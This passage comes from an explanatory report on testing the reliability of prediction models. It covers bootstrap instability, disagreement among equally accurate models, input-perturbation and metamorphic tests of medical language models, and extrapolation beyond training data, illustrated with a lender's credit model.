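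### Retraining on resampled patients

A conventional risk model gives the same patient the same result each time, but it might have given a different one if its developers had collected data on other patients. Medical statisticians estimate this variation with a method called the bootstrap, which needs only the original data. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend that developers always use it to check a new model. The steps are:

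1. Train the model on all n patients and record its prediction for each one.
2. Draw n patients at random from the same data, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole training process on this new sample, including any selection of inputs.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

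An instability plot shows the results, with each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and the predictions from all the new models on the vertical axis. If the points stay close to the diagonal, retraining makes little difference. A tall column of points means that the prediction for that patient depends heavily on which sample the developers used.

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, applied the method to data on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack. They trained a model to predict death within 30 days from eight inputs, including age and blood pressure. They then did the same with only 500 of the patients:

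| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average difference between original and retrained predictions | 0.28 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| The same average for the most affected patient | 2.7 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
| Range of predictions for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15–25% | about 0–80% |

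The AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was slightly better for the small sample. It also changed little after retraining, with 95% of the retrained models scoring between 0.77 and 0.82. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have had no reason to prefer the model trained on the larger sample, although models retrained on the small sample could put the same patient's risk anywhere from almost zero to 80%.

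Riley and Collins found a similar pattern in a simulation. They trained 1,000 models, each on 100 new people drawn from an invented population, so they didn't have to reuse the same data. The average predicted risk was fairly steady, between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models. But for one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 people in each sample, predictions for such a person could be wrong by about 10 percentage points.

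More data is the most reliable remedy for instability, but the amount needed depends on the model. The full heart attack data contained about 356 deaths for each parameter the model had to estimate, and the small sample of 500 patients contained about four. Riley and colleagues put the minimum for this model at around seven. If 10% of the lender's 40,000 training loans ended in default, a scorecard with eight parameters would have 500 defaults for each. A regression with 1,000 parameters would have only four, so it could be as unstable as the heart attack model trained on the small sample. Averaging many models or shrinking a model's weights reduces instability but doesn't remove it.

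The bootstrap can't provide the guarantee that Kim and Barber proved impossible without assumptions, because it only resamples the records the developer already has. If those 500 patients all came from one unusual hospital, every retrained model would reflect the same bias.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate but give different predictions for the same person. The models trained on resampled data from the 500 patients are an example. Multiplicity can also arise from a single data set when a developer chooses between methods or inputs that perform equally well.

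This instability matters most when a prediction determines a decision. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. With the 500-patient model, some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below that threshold under a retrained model. If the chance is 20%, two newly trained models would disagree about whether to treat such a patient 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). With the full data, the instability was small except for patients very close to the threshold.

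Large variation in a prediction doesn't always change the decision. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* reports an instability plot for a model that predicts children's mental health. For a child with a predicted risk of 20%, 95% of the retrained models gave a risk between 10% and 30%. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so all of those models would have put the child in the high-risk group.

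A model can be useful even when many of its individual predictions are unstable. Riley and colleagues give the example of prescribing statins to people whose predicted risk of heart disease is above 10%. This may reduce heart disease in the population even if another model would have chosen partly different people. A bank could defend its scorecard in the same way by pointing to its total losses. But this doesn't answer an applicant who asks why the bank refused them when half of its equally good models would have approved them.

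The lender can at least find these applicants before deciding. It could train 200 models on resampled loans and count how many approve each applicant. If 198 approve, the choice of model hardly matters, but if 110 approve, the lender could ask for more information or pass the application to a loan officer. Training 200 scorecards takes little computation, but training 200 large neural networks could take too much to be practical.

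### Why one trained model isn't enough

All these experiments compare several models or several runs. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) argues that examining a single trained model cannot replace such a comparison when people treat the model's output as a measurement. Two ordinary thermometers should agree, apart from small errors, because temperature doesn't depend on the choice of thermometer. If two equally acceptable versions of a model give systematically different readings, the reading depends partly on the choice of version. Such versions lack what Žliobaitė calls measurement stability. This property belongs to the whole set of models that the same process could have produced, so testing one of them cannot establish it.

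In her example, she used air-quality sensor data to train two simple models to infer temperature. Both used the same humidity readings but different gas sensors, and she tested them on data from a later period. The models had similar average errors, gave similarly reliable uncertainty ranges and were about equally robust to added noise, so a buyer relying on these usual tests could have treated them as interchangeable. But the difference between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

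Žliobaitė chose the sensors to produce this result, so the experiment shows that such disagreement can occur but doesn't measure how often it does. Some engineers might also object that models with different sensors are different instruments, but the logical point doesn't depend on the example.

She accepts that a model without measurement stability can still be good for prediction or for ranking people. Credit scores are often used both to rank people and as measurements. If a bank uses them only to rank this month's applicants, a uniform shift in all the scores does no harm. But if the bank compares a customer's score of 640 with last year's 610 and concludes that the customer has become safer, it is treating the score as a measurement. It should then check that last year's and this year's versions of the model would give the same customer the same score on the same day.

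### Asking a tabular model the same question twice

Retraining is unusually easy to study in tabular foundation models, because changing the examples supplied with a question serves the same role. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) used this to test whether such models give a user the same answer by two different routes.

Suppose a lender wants to know an applicant's chance of default but doesn't know whether she owns her home. It could remove the home-ownership column from its examples and use the model to estimate the chance directly, getting, say, 12%. Or it could keep the column and get three estimates from the model: a 60% chance that she owns her home, a 5% chance of default if she does and a 15% chance if she doesn't. The weighted average is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. Under the rules of probability, the two methods should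 give the same figure.

The second test changes the order of the questions. The chance that the applicant owns her home and defaults is 60% × 5%, or 3%. The lender could also multiply the 12% chance of default by the chance that a defaulter like her owns a home. The result should again be 3%, but if the model puts that chance of ownership at 40%, the result is 4.8%.

Klötergens and colleagues tested six models on predicting categories in ten data sets, and four of those models on predicting numbers in seven data sets. Every model failed both tests on every data set. The gaps were often small on average but large for particular cases. On a credit data set, the two routes in the first test differed for TabFM by an average of 2.5 percentage points and by 19 points in the worst case. For TabPFNv3 on a wine data set, the average gap was 2.1 points and the largest was 66. Gaps were generally larger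 when the models predicted numbers.

The researchers found no strong link between accuracy and consistency overall, although TabFM, which ranked highest for accuracy on the TabArena leaderboard, was the most consistent at predicting categories. TabDPT was among the less consistent models on the second test, even though it had learned by predicting each column of a table from the others, which might seem ideal preparation.

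Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because the second route in the first test gives the model an extra column of past data, and even an ideal learner with few examples could then reach a slightly different answer. But the true probabilities would show no gap in either test, so any gap means that at least one of the model's predictions is wrong. The lender can discover this on the day of the application, without waiting years to see who repays.

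The result also matters for incomplete forms. If an applicant leaves the home-ownership box empty, the lender can drop the column or average over the possible answers. With the models in this study, that choice could move an applicant across the cut-off, so the lender should choose one method in advance and use it for everyone.

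## Experiments that change the input or the environment

When a lender reruns or retrains its model, it keeps each application the same. To test robustness, it keeps the model the same and changes the application or the systems around the model. The procedure is:

1. Choose a change that shouldn't alter the right answer, such as a typing error in an employer's name.
2. Apply the change to a set of test cases.
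3. Run the system on the original and changed versions, then compare its accuracy on the two or count the answers that differ.

The two measures in the last step can disagree. Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 past loans, with and without typing errors:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 890 | 820 |
| Right before, wrong after | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong before, right after | 10 | 80 |
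| Wrong both times | 90 | 20 |
| Accuracy before and after | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Decisions that changed | 2% | 16% |

Typing errors reverse 160 of model D's decisions, but its accuracy stays the same because half of the reversals happen to correct a mistake. Both models therefore look perfectly robust when judged by accuracy alone.

The same can happen when language models receive irrelevant extra text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) split its measurements at random into two halves and checked whether the model did better or worse on the same questions in both. If the changes were due to chance, the correlation between the halves would be about zero. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.35 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, so some questions are consistently more sensitive to the extra text than others.

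Some answers would have changed even if the input had not been altered. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which pick from fixed options instead of writing text. Each model answered 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, three times. The least stable model changed its answer at least once on 7.7% of the questions. Testers should therefore also run the original cases twice, or they may blame typing errors for changes that a rerun alone would have produced.

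Testers also have to decide in advance how to count a change from "yes" to "maybe". In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), a loosely related claim caused this change in three models on one question. The program that reads the answers can also fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports such failures for 1.4% of direct answers and 2.1% of answers with step-by-step reasoning.

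### Graded corruption and adversarial search

In graded corruption, the tester applies the same kind of error in increasing amounts. The lender could blur its scanned payslips in ten steps, find the step at which accuracy drops below 85%, and ask for a new scan whenever a payslip is blurrier than that. AESIA's exercise, which changes 5% of the words in a complaint, tests only one amount of error.

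*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 40 kinds of change to eight types of medical image. On questions about the images, the performance of specialised medical models fell by less than 20%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, fell by 54%. Among models that outline structures in an image, those adapted with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, degraded almost twice as much as fully retrained ones.

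An adversarial search uses the system's own outputs to find the most damaging change. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.70 and approves anyone above 0.60. The tester tries 50 harmless-looking edits, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and tries another 50 on top of it. If each round lowers the score by 0.03, the approval becomes a refusal after four rounds, or 200 trials.

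*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) found that an automated search led models to abandon a median of 94% of the medical exam answers they had first got right. However, some of the search's changes, such as inverting the question, can also alter the right answer. Ordinary users would see a lower failure rate because the search is designed to find cases where models fail.

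### Paraphrase and fault injection

A paraphrase test rewords a request without changing its meaning, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Testers often use a language model to write the rewordings. Cruder versions imitate human mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* added typing errors, deleted words and substituted words that sound alike, for example changing "How did voxelotor affect" to "How deed voxelotor affect".

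Fault injection instead changes the environment by making the agent's tools fail with a set probability, either by returning an error or by not responding in time. Suppose the lender's agent makes five calls to outside systems for each file, and each call independently fails 20% of the time. At least one call then fails on 67% of files. An agent that gives up after any failure could finish only about a third of its files, while one that tries each call up to three times would get all five responses on 96% of them.

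In Rabanser and colleagues' tests of AI agents, rewording the instructions still separated the better models from the worse ones, but injecting faults mostly did not, because most models scored close to the maximum. Both scores compare average accuracy, so they could hide changes in individual outcomes.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test works even when nobody knows the right answer, because it checks a relation that must hold between two outputs. For example, listing an applicant's debts in a different order should not change the decision. Other relations, such as monotonicity and scaling, require the output to change in a certain way. If a lender converts every amount from dollars to cents, for instance, the estimated loss should become 100 times as large.

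The two-route test that Klötergens and colleagues ran on tabular models works this way. The two outputs must relate to each other as the rules of probability require. A failure doesn't show which output is wrong.

The tester also needs cases where the output should change, to catch a model that gives everyone the same answer. If a model gives the same confident diagnosis after the tester removes the scan, it can't have relied on the scan. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) included missing and substituted images among its five stress tests, and found that models with similar leaderboard scores behaved very differently.

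### Altered exam questions

Many of the published experiments come from medicine, where language models do well on licensing exams and hospitals want to know what those scores are worth. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right option. They tested six models on 68 questions in both forms, asking them to reason step by step:

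| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by between 26 and 37 points. The two reasoning models fell least, but the sizes of the drops are uncertain because there were only 68 questions. For o3-mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.8 to 29.7 points.

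Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, so the drops suggest that the models partly match familiar patterns. That is plausible, but the altered questions may also be harder. A model can answer the original by picking the likeliest of four options, even without high confidence, whereas the altered version requires enough confidence to reject three tempting options. Doctors might also score lower on the altered version, but none took the test. The experiment therefore shows that the scores depend heavily on the form of the question, but it doesn't show exactly why.

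*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) prepares similar alterations on a much larger scale. It covers more than 38,000 questions and can alter 68% of them, some by the same substitution and others by removing the answer options.

Another design adds a distracting sentence to the question and leaves the answer options unchanged. *EXCISE* (2026) wrote each sentence to promote one particular wrong option, then examined questions that models had answered correctly without it. The models switched to the promoted option on 57–78% of the questions where they had only narrowly preferred the right one, and on 10–25% of those where their preference had been strongest. A hospital could therefore use a model's margin between options to decide which answers a doctor should check, but even answers with a wide margin can switch.

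### Altered patient messages

Patients' messages don't read like exam questions, so other researchers have changed how messages are written. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine such changes, including adding extra spaces, adding typing errors, making the tone anxious and swapping the patient's gender. They left out cases in which gender was medically relevant. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

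Comparing the two sets of advice is in effect a metamorphic test, since it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Advice on managing at home shifted by 6.4% with extra spaces and by 12.9% with more colourful language. Advice on seeing a clinician shifted by at most 5.4%. Using clinicians' labels, the researchers also found that most of the changes led to more errors in which patients got too little care. With extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

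In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with doctors. They used 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases and took the majority view of three doctors on each original message as the right answer. On the originals, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the average doctor 90.5%, but GPT-4o lost 10.1 points when the same complaint was written in more colourful language. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the originals but never lost more than 3.6 points, so the most accurate model was not the most robust.

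The models in this later study tended to recommend unnecessary care, often more so after the changes, whereas those in the earlier study recommended too little. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and cases differ, but a hospital can't assume that a model confused by unusual wording will recommend too much care rather than too little.

### Newer models

The largest drops come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Later models still change correct answers, though some of the losses are smaller. *CLEAR* (2026) gradually added wrong options to MedQA questions:

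| Wrong options | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 90.5% |

Part of each fall is inevitable, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. If GPT-5.2 could answer 91% of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest, it would score 95.5% with one wrong option and 92.8% with four. The lower chance of guessing correctly therefore explains about half of its five-point fall, and the extra options seem to have caused errors on another 2.3% of questions. For GPT-4o, the same calculation attributes errors on 4.1% of questions to the extra options.

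*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. On one test, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in nine of 40 cases, considerably more than the others. On a test of recognising urgent cases, all four had the same low flip rate of about 5%. These models' robustness seems to depend on the task, so a good result on urgency doesn't show that a model is robust in diagnosis.

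The best models now score so high on unaltered questions that the scores hardly distinguish between them. Freyer and colleagues tested 15 configurations of generative models, including GPT-6 Luna, and recorded accuracy of up to 96.9% on MedQA. Because they did not alter the questions, this score is not evidence that the newest models have become robust.

### Data errors in TabPFN

A tabular foundation model uses past cases as worked examples, so a mistake in an old loan record can affect a new applicant whose own form is correct. Papastergios and Gounaris (2025), in *Out in the Wild*, tested this on the second version of TabPFN in more than 10,000 experiments on 67 data sets. They put errors into 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows, in about a fifth of the columns, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random choices. They compared clean data with data that had errors only in the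 new cases and data that had errors in the worked examples too.

TabPFN converts each row into lists of numbers, called internal representations, before making a prediction. The researchers measured how far these representations moved from their error-free versions and how well a simple classifier could use them to tell the classes apart.

| Error | Example in a loan file | Result |
|---|---|---|
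| Missing values | The income box is empty | Usually the least harmful |
| Wrong scale | Income is 10, 100 or 1,000 times too large | Faulty rows stood out almost perfectly from clean ones, but clean examples helped least |
| Swapped categories | "Employed" becomes "retired" | The most harmful, but clean examples helped most |

When the worked examples contained errors, the representations of correct rows moved too, and they moved further as the errors became more common. The lender therefore has a reason to clean its past records even if it checks every new application carefully. The results suggest cleaning the categories first, and once cleaned, the records can be used for many applicants.

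It's less clear how much this would affect decisions. The simple classifier's AUC fell as errors increased, but its averages stayed at about 0.91 or above. Papastergios and Gounaris didn't measure the accuracy of TabPFN's own predictions. A representation can change a lot without changing the predicted class, so the lender would still have to add errors to its own data and count the decisions that change.

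### Changes that alter the right answer

An alteration can change the right answer, as with the complaints in AESIA's example, so unchecked alterations can be badly misleading. Bedi and colleagues started with 100 altered questions, and a clinician confirmed "None of the other answers" as correct in only 68. Without that check, a perfect model could have scored as low as 68%, and the testers' mistake would have caused the whole 32-point drop.

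The remedy is to have experts check the altered cases. In *EXCISE*, two reviewers independently judged 100 randomly chosen questions. Neither found any where the added sentence changed the right option or where a clinician would use it as evidence. If their judgement is sound, the share of spoiled questions is below 3%, at 95% confidence. This strongly supports treating the switched answers as real errors.

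For their 2026 study, Gourabathina and colleagues showed the altered messages to doctors as well, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. They then repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation had stayed the same:

| | Average change in accuracy after the alterations, in points |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
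| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The doctors were steady partly because the researchers selected cases on which doctors had been steady. The models' losses are more informative, and they range from slight to severe. However, the researchers accept that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A doctor might recommend a visit after reading either version but want it sooner after one of them.

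Checks like these answer the objection well for the changes they cover, but they take a lot of work. For this one, doctors made 7,356 judgements on 671 cases. A lender could check a random sample of its altered files, as *EXCISE* did, and discard any type of change that often spoils the answer.

### Deriving tests from a specification

A change to the input that doesn't affect the right answer can still have little to do with the risks of a particular use. For example, random letters are easy to add to a patient's message, but a pharmacy may be much more worried about a customer who forgets to mention another medicine.

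*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published up to September 2025. Only 11 relied on questions or tasks that a clinician could plausibly pose in routine work. Most of the others didn't meet this standard because they used deliberate deception that wouldn't arise in ordinary care.

The standard is somewhat too strict for deciding what is worth testing. The reviewers counted one study as implausible because it changed a patient's attributes. But a man and a woman may well send the same complaint, and a hospital needs to know whether they would get the same advice. Deceptive inputs also matter wherever someone has a reason to deceive the system. Still, the review shows that a high failure rate in the literature may be weak evidence about ordinary use.

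*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing tests on how the model will be used. Developers would list the situations that matter most for a task, and testers would turn each one into a few measurable tests. Each situation needs to specify robustness "of what" and "to what", the two details that Tamponi and colleagues ask for.

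One of their two examples is a chatbot for medicines sold without a prescription. The specification covers conversations of up to 12 turns, drug interactions, dosage limits, stock, missing patient information and several other matters. A tester could turn four of its lines into tests like these:

| Line in the specification | Possible change | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and typing errors | Reword a request for a painkiller | Same product and dose |
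| Partly missing patient information | Delete the patient's age | Asks for it, or declines |
| Limited authority to prescribe | Replace the painkiller with a prescription-only drug | Declines |
| Non-existent drugs | Replace the painkiller with an invented name | Doesn't recommend it |

The chatbot should give the same answer only in the first of these tests. In the others its response should change, and a generic test for unchanged answers would wrongly pass a chatbot whose response did not.

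Their other example, a system that drafts reports on MRI scans, has to handle scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults and comparisons of up to five images. It may decline to draft a report if the image quality is too low. A conventional test might add a fixed amount of random noise to every scan, whereas a test based on the specification would imitate the blur that appears when a patient moves.

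The proposal is a sensible answer to the objection, and it would help with the vagueness of rules such as the EU's AI Act, because an authority could check a company's tests against a written list. It would also improve on common practice. Of the more than 50 biomedical models that Xian and colleagues examined, about 31% had no robustness assessment, and the most common evidence for the rest was similar performance on several data sets.

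However, Xian and colleagues did not check by experiment whether such tests predict failures in use better than generic ones. A specification can also omit a risk that nobody foresaw, and a company that writes its own has some incentive to leave out situations its product handles badly. Xian and colleagues recommend seeking endorsement from the wider research community, which should make such omissions harder. They also accept that the two kinds of test overlap and can be used together, so a pharmacy could first run the tests on its list and then use an adversarial search to look for failures the list doesn't cover.

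## Experiments outside the training data

A robustness test starts from a case similar to those in the training data. On cases that the training data didn't cover, a model's output depends largely on how models of its type extend the patterns they have learned.

### What each type of model does beyond the data

Suppose a developer trains several models on the rule y = 2x, using examples from x = 0 to x = 10, and then tests them at x = 15, where the correct answer is 30.

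| Type of model | Prediction at x = 15 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or tree ensemble | About 20 | It returns one value for every x above its last split |
| Linear model | 30 | It continues the line |
| Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel | Near its prior mean, such as 0 | The influence of the examples fades with distance |
| Neural network with ReLU units | Usually near 30 | It becomes a straight line beyond the data |

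All four can be almost perfect on held-out cases between 0 and 10, so an ordinary test set gives no warning of these differences.

A Gaussian process predicts from nearby examples and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Far from any example, its prediction returns to the value the developer assumed before fitting the model. That might be 0, or 10 if the developer used the average of the training answers. The prediction is poor, but the stated uncertainty also grows, which doesn't happen with a tree. If the developer chose a linear kernel, the process would instead continue the line.

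ReLU units calculate max(0, x), like the neuron in the one-neuron loan model. Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021) that simple networks of these units quickly become linear in any direction away from the training data. This helps when the true rule is a straight line. If the rule is y = x², a network with the right slope at the edge of the data predicts 200 at x = 15 and 500 at x = 30, but the correct values are 225 and 900. The linear model does worse, predicting about 133 at x = 15, and the tree stays at about 100.

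Networks can behave differently with images and other complex inputs. Katie Kang and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. A lender's model could therefore assign roughly the average risk to every very unusual applicant.

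### Whether almost every case is an extrapolation

Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that models with many inputs nearly always extrapolate. They count a case as interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training case. For independent, normally distributed inputs, the number of records needed to enclose most new cases grows roughly as 2 raised to half the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that is about 1.1 quadrillion records.

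Checking each input separately rarely shows that a new applicant is outside the hull. With 40,000 records and 100 independent inputs, a new applicant is almost certainly outside the convex hull of the training data but has a 99.5% chance of falling within the training range on every input.

The argument is correct under its definition, but that definition isn't very useful for testing. Nearly all of the lender's 10,000 held-out loans would also lie outside the hull, yet the model still gets 90% of them right. A case's distance from the data matters more, as does whether the pattern continues in that direction.

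### Building the test

A tester can't collect cases from the future, but can hide part of the existing data in a way that imitates it:

- **Later dates.** This is the out-of-time test that the US bank guidance suggests.
- **Whole groups.** The lender keeps all loans from one branch or region out of training, so that the test uses a branch the model has never met.
- **Highest values.** It sorts the loans by loss and holds out the largest.

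The choice of held-out data should follow the intended use. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same transaction records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can test on a random sample of them, because the unchecked transactions come from the same pool. The other wants to block new fraud and needs to test on later dates, because a random split would let the model learn from transactions made after the ones it has to judge.

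A wrong split can change which model looks best. *Beyond IID* compared model rankings from grouped and random splits on two data sets with natural groups. About a quarter of the model pairs swapped places on one data set and a fifth on the other. Such mistakes may be common. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) found in *TABRED* that the usual benchmarks for tabular data contain too little data that changes over time.

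Holding out the applicants with the highest outcomes ensures that the test outcomes lie above the training range, except where they tie with the highest training outcome. Holding out later dates or whole groups doesn't ensure extrapolation, since the held-out applicants may all resemble those in the training data.

### The top fifth of answers

*TabularMath*, which uses this last design, contains 114 tasks of 2,048 rows each. In the main test, Cheng and colleagues gave each method 102 rows to learn from and 26 to predict. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the answer after rounding to a whole number. On the 100 tasks from school-level problems, they compared random rows with the top fifth of answers:

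| Method | Correct, random rows | Correct, highest answers | Median R², highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| TabM (neural network) | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2.5 (tabular foundation model) | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Linear regression | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (language model) | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
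| PySR (formula search) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

R² measures how closely predictions match the correct answers. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model that does only as well as always predicting the average of the test answers, and negative for a model that does worse. It can be very high even when every prediction is wrong. If the answers have a standard deviation of 100 and a model's predictions are always one unit too high, its R² is 0.9999 and its accuracy is zero.

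TabPFN v2.5 follows the trend beyond its examples better than the other models for tables, but seldom finds the exact rule. More data barely helped. With the full 2,048 rows, its accuracy on random rows rose to 62.0%, while its accuracy on the highest answers was 8.2%. PySR searches for a short formula that fits the numbers, and a correct formula also holds outside the training data. It answered every held-out question correctly in 72 of the 100 tasks, so the rows did contain the information needed to find the rule.

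GPT-OSS-120B, which received the rows as text, tended to succeed or fail completely on each task. It solved about a third of the tasks and got no answers right in most of the others, so it had decent accuracy but a poor median R².

These results are severe partly because of the scoring. A lender that calculates fees needs exact answers, but one that estimates losses can tolerate a $20 error and should pay more attention to R². TabPFN's median R² still fell from 0.999 on random rows to 0.76. PySR also had an advantage, since the tables contain no noise and many follow formulas built from the operations it searches. On 13 tasks from a harder mathematics competition, it got only 15.7% of the highest answers right, and TabPFN v2.5 got none. Loan losses follow no exact formula, so a lender can't expect a formula search to extrapolate them accurately.

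### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a much larger test with real data. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and often beat physics-based models on standard measures. Record-breaking weather tests their ability to extrapolate because a record exceeds everything previously observed at that place, and forecasts can be checked against observations within days.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), by Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues, uses such events to compare the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors were larger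 when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

This looks like a less severe version of the tree that predicts 20 when the answer is 30, but extrapolation may not fully explain it. Developers usually train these models to minimise average error, which favours forecasts between the possible outcomes. Such forecasts are too mild whenever an extreme occurs, even one within the training range. Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken also favours models that predict too many records. However, the AI models predicted records too rarely overall, so the choice of days can't fully explain the result.

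A local record may also be ordinary elsewhere. A temperature of 40°C would be extraordinary in Edinburgh but not in Seville, and a global model is trained on data from both cities. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed all strong cyclones, categories 3 to 5, from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. The retrained model's forecasts of category 5 storms were too weak. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, because it had learned from storms in other basins.

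For the lender, this suggests that a lack of high earners in one branch's records may matter less if other branches' records include them. The weather models in both studies date from 2022 and 2023, so their errors are weak evidence of how large the problem is in newer models.

### Later dates and new groups

*Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena, a collection of 142 data sets that its developers selected by hand from 1,128. They tested 11 models, three of them tabular foundation models. For data sets with a time order, they trained the models on all data before a chosen date and tested them on the period after it. They moved the date earlier and repeated the test as long as at least half the data remained for training.

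At least one foundation model clearly beat every conventional model on half of the data sets and matched the best of them on another fifth. The foundation models did best on small tables and random splits. They also seemed weak when tested on later dates, but 57% of the data sets with a time order had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the researchers allowed for size and other features of the data, only having more than 100,000 rows and testing on groups absent from training still clearly hurt the foundation models' ranking.

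A lender with 40,000 loans could therefore reasonably try a foundation model for next year's applicants, but should be more careful about using one in a new region. BeyondArena compared tuned conventional models with foundation models on their default settings, and its way of preparing grouped data put one foundation model, TabPFN-2.6, at a disadvantage. Several of the researchers also helped build the foundation models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the models' weakness. However, BeyondArena ranks models against each other, and a model can rank first on a new region even if it loses much of its accuracy there.

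Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested an earlier version of TabPFN against six other models. Under distribution shift, on nine data sets, its average rank was 4.25 out of seven. CatBoost and XGBoost, both tree ensembles, did better, averaging 2.00 and 2.25. Trees did worst in *TabularMath*, but their inability to predict a number above their training range does no harm on these nine data sets, which only require a choice between categories.

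The researchers also removed inputs and filled the gaps with substitute values, as a lender might if a credit bureau stopped supplying a field. On two-category tasks, removing 40% of the inputs cut TabPFN v2's accuracy from 85.2% to 72.5%. The researchers describe the model as especially vulnerable to missing inputs, but their figures only partly support that. XGBoost's accuracy fell further, from 84.2% to 62.4%, and on tasks that involved predicting numbers, TabPFN v2's error grew less than every other model's except one.

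Results for one version of TabPFN may not hold for the next. The 2025 tests favoured v2 for data with balanced categories, while *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2.5 in Open Environments* recommends v2.5 for imbalanced data. The difference matters in lending, where defaults are usually much rarer than repayments. Both versions performed best under covariate shift, in which only the mix of applicants changes.

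Industrial users have begun similar tests. *Beyond Accuracy* examines tabular foundation models on two sets of engine data, and uses artificial functions to compare the models' behaviour inside and outside the training range. Performance depended on the amount of training data and on how many separate predictions the model averaged. An engineer would therefore have to record both settings for a test result to be useful.

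### Ordinary accuracy as a predictor

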